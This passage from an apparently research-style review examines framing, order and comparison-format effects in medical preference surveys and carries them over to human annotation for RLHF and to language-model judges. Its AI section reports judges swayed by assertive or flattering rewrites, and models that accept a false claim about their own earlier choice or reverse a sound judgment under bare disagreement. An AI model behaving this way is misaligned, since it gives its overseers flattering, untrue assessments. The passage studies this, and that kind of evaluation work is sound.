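People new to a task may base their first answers on whatever is easiest to notice. Practice lets them learn the format before their answers count. In the study by Pinto-Prades and colleagues, preference reversals fell sharply after the first round and then leveled off. This suggests that a short practice round could provide most of the benefit, although the study didn't compare the students with a group that practiced on different questions.

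For surveys that people complete alone, the FDA's 2016 guidance recommends a tutorial and a quiz before the main questions. Researchers should keep the quiz results as evidence that participants understood the benefits and harms. A quiz on the facts is safer than practice questions about preferences. If a tutorial shows someone choosing the cautious treatment, participants may think caution is the expected answer, which would introduce another framing effect.

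Researchers also need to test the wording, because practice can't fix a question that people misunderstand. FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft guideline for studies of drugs, describes two stages of testing. In pretesting, a few patients think aloud as they answer, which reveals ambiguous wording. A larger group then completes the survey under realistic conditions in a pilot, to reveal technical faults, dropouts and poor data.

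Even a very small pilot test can reveal confusing wording. Quaife and Chiandet tried their contraceptive survey on 11 people and found that some read "three-monthly" as three times a month, so they changed it to "one every 3 months". With the original wording, the statistical model would have estimated the value of one schedule partly from the answers of people who were picturing another.

### Letting people choose neither option

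An opt-out lets people decline when they dislike both options, instead of forcing them to pick one. *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues, 2014) compared the two designs with 781 Dutch patients who had type 2 diabetes. The patients chose between lifestyle programs that differed in diet and exercise schedules, consultation format (individual or group), expected weight loss and cost.

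Each patient answered nine questions twice, once with an opt-out and once without. Some saw the opt-out version first and the others second. When patients could decline, they chose a program 54% of the time on average. The share who always opted out is 21.4% in the paper's abstract and 21.6% in its text, and 22.8% never opted out.

The researchers estimated a separate model from each version and used the weights to calculate how much patients would pay for each improvement.

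| Estimate | Forced choice | With opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an extra €100 a year in cost | −0.97 | −0.78 |
| Weight of 10 kg more weight loss | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Value of 10 kg more weight loss | €77 | €98 |
| Value of individual consultations over groups of 10 | €114 | €134 |
| Value of a general exercise schedule over a flexible one | €44 | €19 |

The coefficient for losing 10 kg hardly changed (0.75 to 0.76), but the coefficient for cost shrank by about 20% (0.97 to 0.78). The value of the weight loss is calculated from the ratio of the two, so it rose from €77 to €98. The confidence intervals for these two values overlapped, as did those for consultations. Only the change in the value of the exercise schedule was statistically significant.

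The attributes ranked in the same order of importance in both versions, so a researcher interested only in that ranking could have used either one. But a program designer could have reached different conclusions about which exercise schedule to offer. In the forced version, a general schedule had the highest weight, at 0.18, compared with 0.08 for an elaborate one prepared mostly by a coach. With the opt-out, the elaborate schedule had the higher weight, at 0.13 compared with 0.01. These gaps are small enough that the reversal could be due to chance.

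Veldwijk and colleagues argue that the opt-out also broke the usual logistic model's assumption that a new option takes the same proportion of people from each existing one. In 13 of the 18 different questions, the percentages moving from the two programs to the opt-out differed by more than five points. If these are percentages of all patients, this test can fail even when the assumption holds. For example, if 70% choose program A and 30% choose B, and the opt-out takes 40% of each group, A loses 28 points and B loses 12, a difference of 16 points.

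The hardest question is what an opt-out means. Some patients probably didn't want any program, while others may have opted out because comparing five attributes was hard. Veldwijk and colleagues think both happened, because patients with less education opted out more often, and so did patients who saw the opt-out version first. They interpret the second result as learning, since patients who had already made nine forced choices would have found the task easier and had less reason to avoid it.

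Neither result is conclusive. Less educated patients might have liked the programs less. Patients who had just picked nine programs might have kept picking them to be consistent, just as people who answered one version of the EQ-5D seemed to carry their answers over to the next. More than half of the patients (53.6%) had said earlier that they would probably or certainly not join a lifestyle program, far more than the share who always opted out. The researchers recommend asking people why they declined, which would help separate these explanations.

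They also propose a compromise called a dual response, in which everyone first chooses between the two options and then says whether they would decline both if they could. The first answer shows how people weigh the attributes, and the second shows whether either option is good enough. This adds one short question per comparison and prevents people from using the opt-out to skip the harder choice between the two options. However, the first choice is still forced, and people who dislike both options may answer it at random.

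An opt-out is not always appropriate. Quaife and Chiandet left it out because all their participants already used contraception and the researchers did not want to estimate how many women would use any. Peasgood and colleagues planned to test a different answer, which lets people say that treating either of two groups of patients is equally valuable. That answer suits people who are indifferent, while an opt-out suits people who reject both alternatives. A form that offers only one of these answers will mix indifferent people with those who reject both alternatives.

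### Repeated questions and obvious answers

Repeating a question measures how stable answers are. A dominance check measures whether people notice that one option is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one, such as a treatment that works better, costs less and has the same side effects. In the E22 draft, FDA also suggests asking for the same fact in two ways, such as age and year of birth, and recording how long people take.

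These checks are useful for separating framing effects from noise and for showing when a survey is too confusing. They don't reduce framing effects, because someone can answer carefully, pass every check and still be influenced by the word "die".

A study's reported consistency also depends on how it defines consistency. Veldwijk and colleagues automatically counted every opt-out as consistent, and report that patients gave consistent answers to 93% of the repeated questions on average. Patients chose a program only 54% of the time, so the 7% of answers that were inconsistent must all come from that 54%. This means that when patients did choose a program, their two choices conflicted about 13% of the time.

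A dominance check can't reliably identify careless people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 participants are guessing and the other 900 each have a 5% chance of misreading the check. With two options, 50 of the guessers fail, and so do 45 of the attentive participants. Nearly half of the people who fail are paying attention, and the other 50 guessers remain in the data. More checks would catch more guessers but make the survey longer.

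Some people have good reasons for choosing the "worse" option. In *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009) had participants think aloud during a discrete choice experiment. Standard tests classified some participants as irrational even though their spoken reasoning made sense. They had often inferred something the question did not state. For example, a patient might suspect that a cheaper treatment is lower quality. This resembles the information leakage that Sher and McKenzie describe.

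### What happens when researchers exclude people

Excluding everyone who fails a check can bias the sample. People who find a choice difficult are more likely to change their answer, so those who remain have stronger preferences than the population.

Suppose 100 people each have a 70% chance of choosing surgery over drugs whenever a researcher asks. If their two answers are independent, 49 choose surgery twice, 9 choose drugs twice and 42 switch. If the researcher drops the 42 who switch, surgery's share rises from 70% to 49/58, or 84%. In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between surgery and drugs doubles from ln(70/30), or 0.85, to ln(49/9), or 1.69. Dropping these people makes the data look cleaner, but it also makes the model greatly overstate how much people prefer surgery.

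Researchers can't tell from a switched answer whether someone was guessing, which would justify excluding them, or was torn between two good options. Exclusion can also skew the sample. If people with less education fail more checks, perhaps because the text is hard to read, the results will represent educated people better than everyone else.

The effect is not always large. Veldwijk and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16.6% of patients who were inconsistent on more than one question, and reported no notable differences. However, they counted opt-outs as consistent, so this result gives limited reassurance about other surveys.

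In the E22 draft, FDA sensibly warns that most checks can't by themselves determine which responses to remove. Researchers should decide in advance how they will use the checks, and if they exclude anyone from the main analysis, they should also report the results with those people included. The second analysis takes very little extra work and shows how much the conclusion depends on the exclusions.

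### Monitoring interviewers

Interviewers can also cause inconsistent answers. The EuroQol Group, which maintains the EQ-5D questionnaire, has a standard protocol for measuring how the public values the questionnaire's health states. Interviewers explain the time trade-off with an example about life in a wheelchair, and the participant then values ten health states. In the first national studies, values depended partly on who conducted the interview.

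In response, the group began checking interviews during data collection, as Ramos-Goñi, Oppe and colleagues (2017) describe in *Quality Control Process for EQ-5D-5L Valuation Studies*. The software flags an interview if the interviewer rushes through the wheelchair example, skips the part about states worse than death, or finishes the ten valuations too quickly. It also flags an interview if the participant values the worst possible health state much more highly than some milder one. Interviewers with many flagged interviews receive more training, and the team can discard their early data.

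Ramos-Goñi and colleagues report better data after the change. This supports the process, but less strongly than a randomized trial would, because the later studies took place in different countries and benefited from experience with the earlier ones. The mechanism is still plausible, since participants who never heard a proper explanation can't give meaningful answers, and statistical correction can't make up for that.

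A later version of the protocol added a feedback step, which Stolk, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) describe in *Overview, Update, and Lessons Learned From the International EQ-5D-5L Valuation Work*. Participants see the health states they valued, ranked by their answers, and can mark any that seem out of place. Researchers can then exclude the marked answers and keep the rest.

Letting participants mark their own mistakes avoids some of the problems with excluding people, because they stay in the sample. But some of the resulting fall in inconsistency is automatic. If someone values a mild state at 0.6 and a clearly worse one at 0.7, marking either answer removes the contradiction, whether or not the remaining value is accurate. Participants might also mark an answer because it looks odd to the interviewer beside them. The fairest test would compare later answers from people who received feedback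 with later answers from people who did not.

### Guidance in 2026

FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, issued on March 30, 2026, replaces its 2016 guidance on medical devices. The new guidance is final but not binding, and companies still choose whether to submit preference studies.

FDA's new guidance lists 12 qualities of a good study, according to *Guidance Breakdown* (2026), a summary by The FDA Group, a private company separate from the agency. One is a design that minimizes framing, anchoring and order effects. Others include tutorials with comprehension quizzes and tests of whether answers are logical and consistent. Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance* describes a new appendix on choosing between methods such as discrete choice experiments and the threshold technique,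 which changes one feature of an option until the person's choice switches. FDA also warns against leaving out an important benefit or risk and against extending results beyond the range of values participants saw.

Drug studies have no equivalent final guideline yet. The International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug regulation across countries, endorsed the E22 draft in November 2025. FDA published it in February 2026, labeled "Not for implementation", and ISPOR's *ICH E22* gives 2027 as the expected date of the final version. Under the draft, researchers should minimize framing and order effects but can choose the method, whereas the 2016 device guidance recommended showing both frames.

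ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, provides more technical advice. FDA's 2016 guidance cites three ISPOR reports on methods such as discrete choice experiments: a 2011 checklist, a 2013 report on experimental design and a 2016 report on statistical analysis. In its new device guidance, FDA still asks researchers to follow standards of this kind.

The ratings below are based on the studies and the logic of each design, not on regulators' recommendations, because a recommendation doesn't show that a design works. In 2016, for example, the FDA used the lung cancer experiment by McNeil and colleagues to illustrate the need to minimize framing. That experiment showed a framing effect but didn't test a way to reduce it.

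| Design | Effect addressed | Strength of evidence in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and mortality figures together | Gain-loss framing | Moderate; in Armstrong and colleagues' trial, people who saw both chose much like those who saw survival alone |
| Charts | Gain-loss framing | Moderate for perceived risk, weaker for treatment choices; best when words and chart both show both outcomes |
| Writing reasons first | Gain-loss framing | Weak; one small trial, and other research suggests that careful thinkers are still susceptible |
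| Information about competing risks | Order of risks and benefits | Moderate; one trial with 663 women |
| Risks and benefits in one table | Order of risks and benefits | Weak; mainly a plausible mechanism |
| Random or balanced order | All order effects | Strong for preventing a consistent tilt across the data; does not remove the effect within each person |
| Practice tasks | Comparison format, early-session order effects | Moderate for fewer preference reversals; indirect for order |
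| Opt-out | Comparison format | Strong that it changes some results; weak that the new results are more accurate |
| Dual response | Comparison format | Weak; a reasonable proposal from Veldwijk and colleagues that their study did not test |
| Repeated questions and dominance checks | None directly; they detect noise and confusion | Strong for measuring noise in a group, weak for deciding whom to exclude |
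| Interviewer monitoring and participant feedback | None directly; they reduce poor explanations and mistakes | Moderate for monitoring, weaker for feedback |

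## Have these designs been tried on AI feedback, and do model judges avoid the problem?

Few researchers have tested these designs on AI feedback. The most thorough attempt is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, in which Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people to compare short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules by driving the vehicle before comparing routes. The researchers therefore knew what participants were trying to achieve, which nobody knows for certain when an annotator prefers one chatbot answer to another.

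### Two ways to judge a route

People can judge a route by its partial return (the points it scores) or by its regret (the points the vehicle gives up by departing from the best possible route).

Suppose the destination is six moves away, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Route A spends three moves going the wrong way to collect a coin, and scores −3 + 1 = −2. The destination is then nine moves away, so the vehicle can still earn 41, for a total of 39 and a regret of 5. Route B spends three moves going straight toward the destination. It scores −3, but the vehicle can still earn 47, for a total of 44 and a regret of 0. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73% of people will choose A if they follow partial return, and that more than 99% will choose B if they follow regret.

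Most algorithms that learn rewards from such choices assume partial return, although earlier research found that regret describes people's choices better. Instead of changing the algorithm, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answered, in three ways:

- They showed people each route's partial return or regret, without telling them to use it. These two groups had 39 and 43 people, and a control group that saw no figures had 42.
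- They trained people to calculate one of the two measures and gave them practice with feedback. Each group had 10 people, who then judged 50 pairs of routes.
- They reworded the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage the use of partial return. A third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage the use of regret. Each group had nine people.

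In a follow-up to the training experiment, people learned a measure on the delivery task and then judged routes in a different game. A follow-up to the question experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could end badly. The tunnels helped distinguish regret from a third measure, the change in expected return, which counts both the points scored and how promising the vehicle's final position is. The question for that measure was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

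### Moving the choices and improving the reward

The researchers hypothesized that each intervention would move people's choices toward the intended measure, and that an algorithm assuming that measure would then learn a reward that more often led to near-perfect driving.

| Intervention | Intended measure | Did choices move toward it? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
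| Showing the quantities | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | No clear change | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | Not significantly | Yes |
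| New question, with tunnels | Regret | Not significantly | Only with larger datasets |

In the original task, both new questions improved the learned reward. With tunnels, only the question about which path people would "prefer to start with" improved it consistently. The question about decision-making improved the reward when the algorithm had many choices to learn from, but made no difference or made it worse when there were few.

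The two hypotheses need separate tests. Training people to use partial return strongly changed their choices but made the learned reward worse, although the researchers write in their conclusion that all the training improved it. They attribute the failure to partial return allowing the same choices to fit several different rewards. For example, if each move loses a point, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change which of two equally long routes scores higher. But each move would then earn a point, so the best plan would be to drive around forever.

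The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker than it appears in the table, because the researchers compared curves without testing the differences statistically. Their tests of the first hypothesis compared individual choices, most of which came from groups of nine or ten people, so one unusual participant could have noticeably affected the results. The result for showing the quantities is the most convincing because those groups were much larger.

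In the tunnel task, the reworded question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved choices toward regret, but not toward the measure it was meant to encourage. Developers who reword an annotation question should therefore test its effect, even when its purpose seems obvious.

### From routes to written answers

The reworded questions asked different things rather than framing the same question in two ways. A route can have good immediate outcomes and still reflect poor decisions, so people who answered the two questions differently may have understood both. A better test of framing would compare a question about keeping patients safe with one about putting fewer patients at risk. The experiment does show that a few words in the question can affect a learned reward, even when everyone knows the same facts and has the same goal.

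The choice between measures also matters less for most language model training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that developers usually treat an answer as a single step, which largely removes the difference between partial return and regret. The difference could matter again in a long conversation. A chatbot that asks what other drugs a patient takes before recommending a painkiller has made a good decision, but it hasn't yet given the patient anything useful. An annotator might mark it down if asked about immediate outcomes but not if asked about decision-making.

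Showing the quantities would be impossible for most written answers, because they have no known score to display. Training is more practical, but in the follow-up, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating in the second game than those who had learned partial return, and their choices did not change. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead. Long calculations would probably be just as tiring for annotators comparing hundreds of medical answers.

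### What developers publish about their annotators

To judge whether a procedure could create framing effects, outsiders need to know how the developer chooses and instructs annotators. D'Alonzo and colleagues focus on these two steps in their analysis of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. They conclude that current disclosures about RLHF are not good enough for outsiders to evaluate whether deployed systems reflect a range of views.

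According to D'Alonzo and colleagues, developers tell annotators in advance what good behavior means, then filter out disagreements or merge them into one signal. The instructions therefore act partly as rules about what a chatbot may say, which is why the researchers compare RLHF with content moderation as well as with surveys. They also find that developers don't meet survey standards for defining the population that annotators represent. A hospital survey, for example, would normally specify whether it describes all patients or only those who had surgery. If developers don't define the population, readers can't tell whose preferences a framing effect has distorted.

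The published instructions that do exist differ considerably. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, collects examples from several companies:

- OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model, told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. When selecting annotators, they counted it against candidates if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time.
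- Anthropic's 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant let crowd workers interpret those two words largely for themselves. The company chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement.
- DeepMind, also in 2022, asked whether an answer broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice".

DeepMind asked annotators to look for faults, whereas a question about which answer is more helpful encourages them to look for merits. Chandrashekar and Fillon's drug experiment suggests that this difference could change the results, but these companies' annotators also differed in many other ways. The companies' practices may have changed since 2022.

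OpenAI's agreement threshold could make a framing effect harder to detect. Suppose the wording of the instructions determined the researchers' answers on 30% of the test items. An annotator unaffected by the wording would agree with them on at most 70% and fall below the threshold. The remaining annotators would agree well with the researchers and one another, partly because the wording affected them all in the same way.

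Whether that is a problem depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators can extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide independent evidence, or decide on behalf of the public. A designer who wants annotators in the first role can reasonably use worked examples and corrections to make them answer as the designer would. The same training would defeat the purpose of the third role, because annotators could no longer decide independently. Coyne also argues that vague instructions leave annotators to guess which role they have, so some may apply company policy while others give their own opinions.

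### Medical designs in an annotation interface

Developers already use several of the designs from medicine, though usually for other reasons. In the table below, "no known test" means that none of the studies described so far tested the design on human feedback about AI, though other studies may have.

| Design | Status for human feedback | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Tie option | In use without a test | Arena allows ties, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" |
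| Opt-out or dual response | No known test | Would show whether either answer is good enough |
| Planned repeats | No known test | Ghafouri and colleagues recommend them |
| Random position | In use without a test | Wu shuffled the two answers for each person |
| Same pair in both orders | No known test | Memory is a problem unless different people see each order |
| Practice and training | Tested on routes; in use for written answers | OpenAI researchers gave annotators about 100 example comparisons in 2019 |
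| Reworded question | Tested on routes | No known test with gain and loss versions |
| Survival and mortality figures together | No known test | Could appear in a panel beside the answers |

Ties are easy to collect, but their effect depends on how the developer handles them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" judgments. Suppose 49 of 100 annotators choose answer A, 21 choose B and 30 can't tell. If the developer drops the 30, a Bradley-Terry model gives A an advantage of ln(49/21), or 0.85. If the developer counts each tie as half a vote for each answer, the advantage falls to ln(64/36), or 0.58. Dropping ties is reasonable if those annotators had no idea which answer was better, but not if they had read both carefully and found them equally good. A dual response would not distinguish these cases, since its second question asks only whether an answer is acceptable.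 The form would need separate options for "equally good" and "not sure".

Developers can also choose the set of answers more carefully. For a study described on its alignment blog, OpenAI had a model imagine different views of the ideal answer to each prompt and write answers reflecting them. The company then randomly picked four for people to judge. This should make it less likely that one style of answer looks better because several weaker versions of it appear beside it, although the design alone doesn't show that it has this effect.

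### Model judges and confident writing

Replacing annotators with a language model would remove some causes of order effects. A model doesn't get bored, and if the developer sends each pair separately, it has no memory of earlier ones. But the developer still has to choose a question and a comparison format.

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tests whether writing style influences a model judge more when it compares two answers or when it scores each one separately. The four judges, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5, first compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and any mistakes. The rewritten answer changed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judge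 scored each answer separately from 1 to 7.

Larger judges were not clearly better. In pairwise comparisons, the average rate across the three styles was 37.8% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 32.8% for the 3-billion-parameter one. For Qwen, the larger model had the lower rate, 32.3% against 38.0% for the smaller one.

Scores often tie, which may explain some of the gap between formats. In another set of tasks, all the answers followed every formatting instruction equally well. The judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will rarely change its preference, but it may also miss real differences.

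The researchers checked for this by making one answer break some of the instructions. Without the change in style, the judges generally identified the better answer in both formats. When the worse answer sounded more assertive, accuracy fell sharply in pairwise comparisons but stayed about the same for separate scores. This is good evidence that separate scoring was more robust on these tasks, where a correct answer was easy to define. It is less clear that developers should use separate scoring for medical explanations, where small differences in emphasis may matter. The MT-Bench experiment also lacked a neutral rewrite, so some preferences might have changed after any rewording.

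The judges were also sensitive to the other answers in the set. In a smaller test, two Llama 3 models ranked answers A and B alongside a third, which the researchers then replaced. When the third answer came last, replacing it reversed the order of A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model. When it came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow for such reversals, but some could come from near-ties, which would not push the data in a consistent direction.

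### When a judge hears that it chose the other answer

Wu tested whether language models notice when someone misreports their choice. The test was a version of the experiment in which people rarely noticed a swapped answer. Fifteen models each compared 200 pairs of answers and explained their choices. The next message calmly referred to the rejected answer as the one the model had preferred and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

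In one example, DeepSeek-V3 first criticized an answer as "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false statement it praised the same answer as clear and relevant.

The better models may have caught the false statement just by rereading their earlier explanations, so Wu repeated the test with models that had given a choice but no reasons. Four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and the surge to over 50% described in the paper's abstract refers to this model alone. Six models still noticed the false statement nearly every time, and one did better without its reasons.

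Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models (Wu left out two others because of a coding error). The message contained no argument, so the models had little reason to change their choices.

These results are not evidence of gain-loss framing. A developer can avoid both problems by recording the first choice and not asking a follow-up question. The problems matter more when a judge discusses an answer over several turns, or when the prompt reveals which answer the developer favors. Models were also more likely to accept the false statement when their first choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference. This measure is rough because a model can disagree with a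 human label and still be confident.

### Task design changes model labels too

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of people and models. The researchers had seven language models label the 3,000 tweets from *Annotation Sensitivity* for hate speech and offensive language. They kept the definitions the same but varied whether the model answered both questions together and in which order, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to give a confidence score. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs.

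The median agreement between repeated runs of a model with the same design, corrected for chance, was 0.91 out of 1. Agreement fell to 0.76 when the design changed, and agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design.

To compare model judges fairly with people, Reiter and colleagues used only the six designs without a confidence score, because none of the layouts shown to people included one.

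| Spread between designs (standard deviation) | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

The models were therefore 1.4 times as sensitive as people for offensive language and 1.9 times as sensitive for hate speech. The abstract gives larger figures for the models, 5.6 to 5.7 points, because it includes the designs with confidence scores. The comparison is imperfect because people and models did not receive the same set of designs. Each human layout also had its own group of annotators, but that probably added to the spread among people, so it doesn't explain why the models varied more.

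An effect could even differ in direction between people and models, or from one model to another. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets labeled offensive by 6.0 points for people, but raised it by 2.7 points for models that answered the offensive-language question first. Showing six tweets at once raised the share labeled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. A developer therefore can't assume that a design will work the same way for a model as it did for people or for another model.

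Asking models for confidence scores did not solve the problem, and it raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 points. Confidence in the offensive-language labels also fell by 6.6 points on average when the same tweets appeared in groups of six. Stated confidence roughly matched how often a model's labels stayed the same under another design, but it predicted agreement with people less well.

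Like the labels from the human layouts, these are for single tweets, not preferences between answers. Reiter and colleagues also did not train models on them, so the study doesn't show how much of the variation a reward model would learn.

### Running both orders

Position bias is the easiest of these problems to fix in a model judge. Wedgwood and colleagues found it in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer can correct for it by asking the judge about each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The judge won't remember the first comparison, whereas a person might. The only drawback is that this doubles the number of calls to the model.

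If the developer can see the judge's probabilities, averaging the log-odds from both orders can correct position bias better than random placement. In the earlier example, A's log-odds were 1.8 in first place and 0.2 in second. Their average is exactly the true advantage of 1, whereas random placement produced 0.87. The average is exact only if the bias adds the same amount to the first response's log-odds in both orders. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* used the probabilities from both orders, and left out OpenAI's GPT models partly because those probabilities were unavailable and the models had a strong position bias.

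When a judge returns only its choice, the developer usually records a tie if the two orders give different winners. If A's true advantage were 1, a judge that always picks the higher-scoring answer would choose A in both orders, because 1 is more than the 0.8 bias toward the first answer. If A's advantage were only 0.5, the judge would choose whichever answer came first, and the developer would record a tie. Recording ties this way removes the bias but also discards the close comparisons, which is how Bansal and colleagues lost nearly half of GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices.

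Swapping the order of the answers does not remove the influence of their wording, because a confident answer sounds confident in either position. The judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* received every pair in both orders, and style still affected their judgments. A developer could hide style by having another model rewrite both answers in the same tone, but the rewrite might remove warnings or expressions of doubt that a good medical answer needs.

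There is also no obvious way to average over instructions. Two answers have only two possible orders, and neither order indicates which answer is better, but a question about quality can be worded in many ways, some of which change the standard being applied. Averaging the results of "Which answer is more helpful?" and "Which answer is less harmful?" mixes two standards, and the developer still has to decide how to weight them.

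A single model judge can also apply the same bias to every pair in a dataset. Human annotators may respond to a frame in different ways, so some of their biases cancel out. The judge's high agreement with itself would also make its labels look reliable. Using several models would help if their biases differed, but not if they had all learned the same preference from similar text or human feedback.

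Gain-loss framing would be much cheaper to test in a model judge than in people. A developer could take the surgery-and-radiation test proposed earlier for annotators and run it on thousands of pairs, showing each pair in both orders. None of the studies above did this, so they don't show whether framing would change a model judge's view of the treatment, as it changed people's in the lung cancer experiment.

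## Can framing effects be corrected after the data are collected?

Once the labels are collected, a developer can't change how the questions were asked and can only estimate how much the presentation shifted people's answers, then remove that shift. Health economists have tried this for more than twenty years with the standard gamble and the time trade-off, two methods for valuing health states that should give the same value for a given state but usually don't.

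### Two values for one health state

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, had 99 students in Rotterdam value three health states with both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Slight problems with walking and everyday activities had an average value of 0.750 in the standard gamble and 0.665 in the time trade-off. The gamble also gave higher values for the other two states, as it had in earlier studies. Using the gamble's value, curing the condition for 20 years would be worth 20 × (1 − 0.750) = 5.0 years in full health. Using the time trade-off's value, it would be worth 6.7 years, so the same treatment would look about a third more valuable.

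The traditional explanation is that the time trade-off undervalues life with the condition. Most people care more about the next few years than about distant ones, so someone who gives up the last two of ten years gives up less than a fifth of what the ten years are worth to them. The method still records 0.8, which is too low. The gamble avoids this error because life with the condition and life after a cure last equally long.

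Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, argues that three other biases matter, one of which is loss aversion. People tend to take life with the condition as their starting point, so in the time trade-off they would lose years in return for better health, and in the gamble they would risk losing their life for it. Because losses weigh more than gains, people give up fewer years and accept a smaller risk of death, and both methods overstate the value of living with the condition.

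Probability weighting also affects the recorded value, which is the chance of a cure at which people accept the gamble. People tend to treat probabilities below roughly 35% as larger than they are and those above it as smaller. A 90% chance of a cure therefore seems less than 90%, so people demand a higher chance before they accept, and the recorded value rises.

The last is scale compatibility, which raises time trade-off values because people answer in years. It is unclear whether it raises or lowers values in the gamble, where people answer with a probability but might focus on the chance of a cure, the chance of death or the certainty of the alternative.

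| Cause | Standard gamble | Time trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Distant years matter less | No effect | Too low |
| Probability weighting | Usually too high | No effect |
| Loss aversion | Too high | Too high |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Too high |

The errors in the time trade-off run in opposite directions and may partly cancel. Bleichrodt warns that adjusting only for the lower value people place on distant years could make the method less accurate, because this would remove the one error that offsets the others. A developer who corrects only one of several biases in preference data could likewise make the data less accurate.

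### Turning 0.90 into 0.65

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, propose a correction for cases where researchers can't go back and discuss the inconsistencies with the person. Let U be the value of the condition, with full health at 1 and death at 0. Starting from the condition, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p and a loss of U with probability 1 − p. The person is undecided when the two feel equally important:

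w(p) × (1 − U) = L × w′(1 − p) × U

Here w and w′ are the weights people give to the probabilities of a gain and a loss, and L is how much more losses count than gains. Solving for U gives

U = w(p) / (w(p) + L × w′(1 − p))

If people took probabilities at face value and weighed losses and gains equally, U would simply be p, as the usual method assumes. The correction instead uses the weighting curve that Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1992:

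w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

Their estimates are g = 0.61 for gains, g = 0.69 for losses and L = 2.25. For someone who accepts the gamble at a 90% chance of a cure, w(0.90) is about 0.712 and w′(0.10) about 0.170. The corrected value is 0.712/(0.712 + 2.25 × 0.170), or 0.65. Correcting for loss aversion alone would give 0.80, and correcting for probability weighting alone (L = 1) would give 0.81.

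*Health Utility Bias* (Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin, 2010) reprints the corrected value for every answer from 0.00 to 0.99. The last two columns below show 1 minus each value, which is what a year of full health would add.

| Answer | Corrected value | Benefit of a cure, uncorrected | Benefit of a cure, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.292 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.420 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.650 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
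| 0.95 | 0.760 | 0.05 | 0.24 |

The correction keeps one person's answers in the same order but changes the distances between them. It raises the benefit of curing a mild condition by the largest percentage, so a health service that adopted it could give treatments for mild conditions much higher priority.

### Do the corrected values agree?

In an experiment, the 2001 correction removed the discrepancy between gamble questions in which people adjust a probability and those in which they adjust the certain outcome. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) extended the comparison to five methods, with 65 economics students. Prospect theory made the answers more consistent when people compared a certain outcome with a gamble. It didn't help when both options were gambles, because the ordinary calculation already gave consistent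 results.

Asking people to compare two risky options may therefore work as well as correcting their answers afterwards, because neither option gives them a safe outcome to protect. Suppose one option is a 35% chance of living with the condition and the other is a smaller chance of full health, with death as the alternative in both. Someone who finds a 28% chance of full health equally good values the condition at 0.28/0.35, or 0.8.

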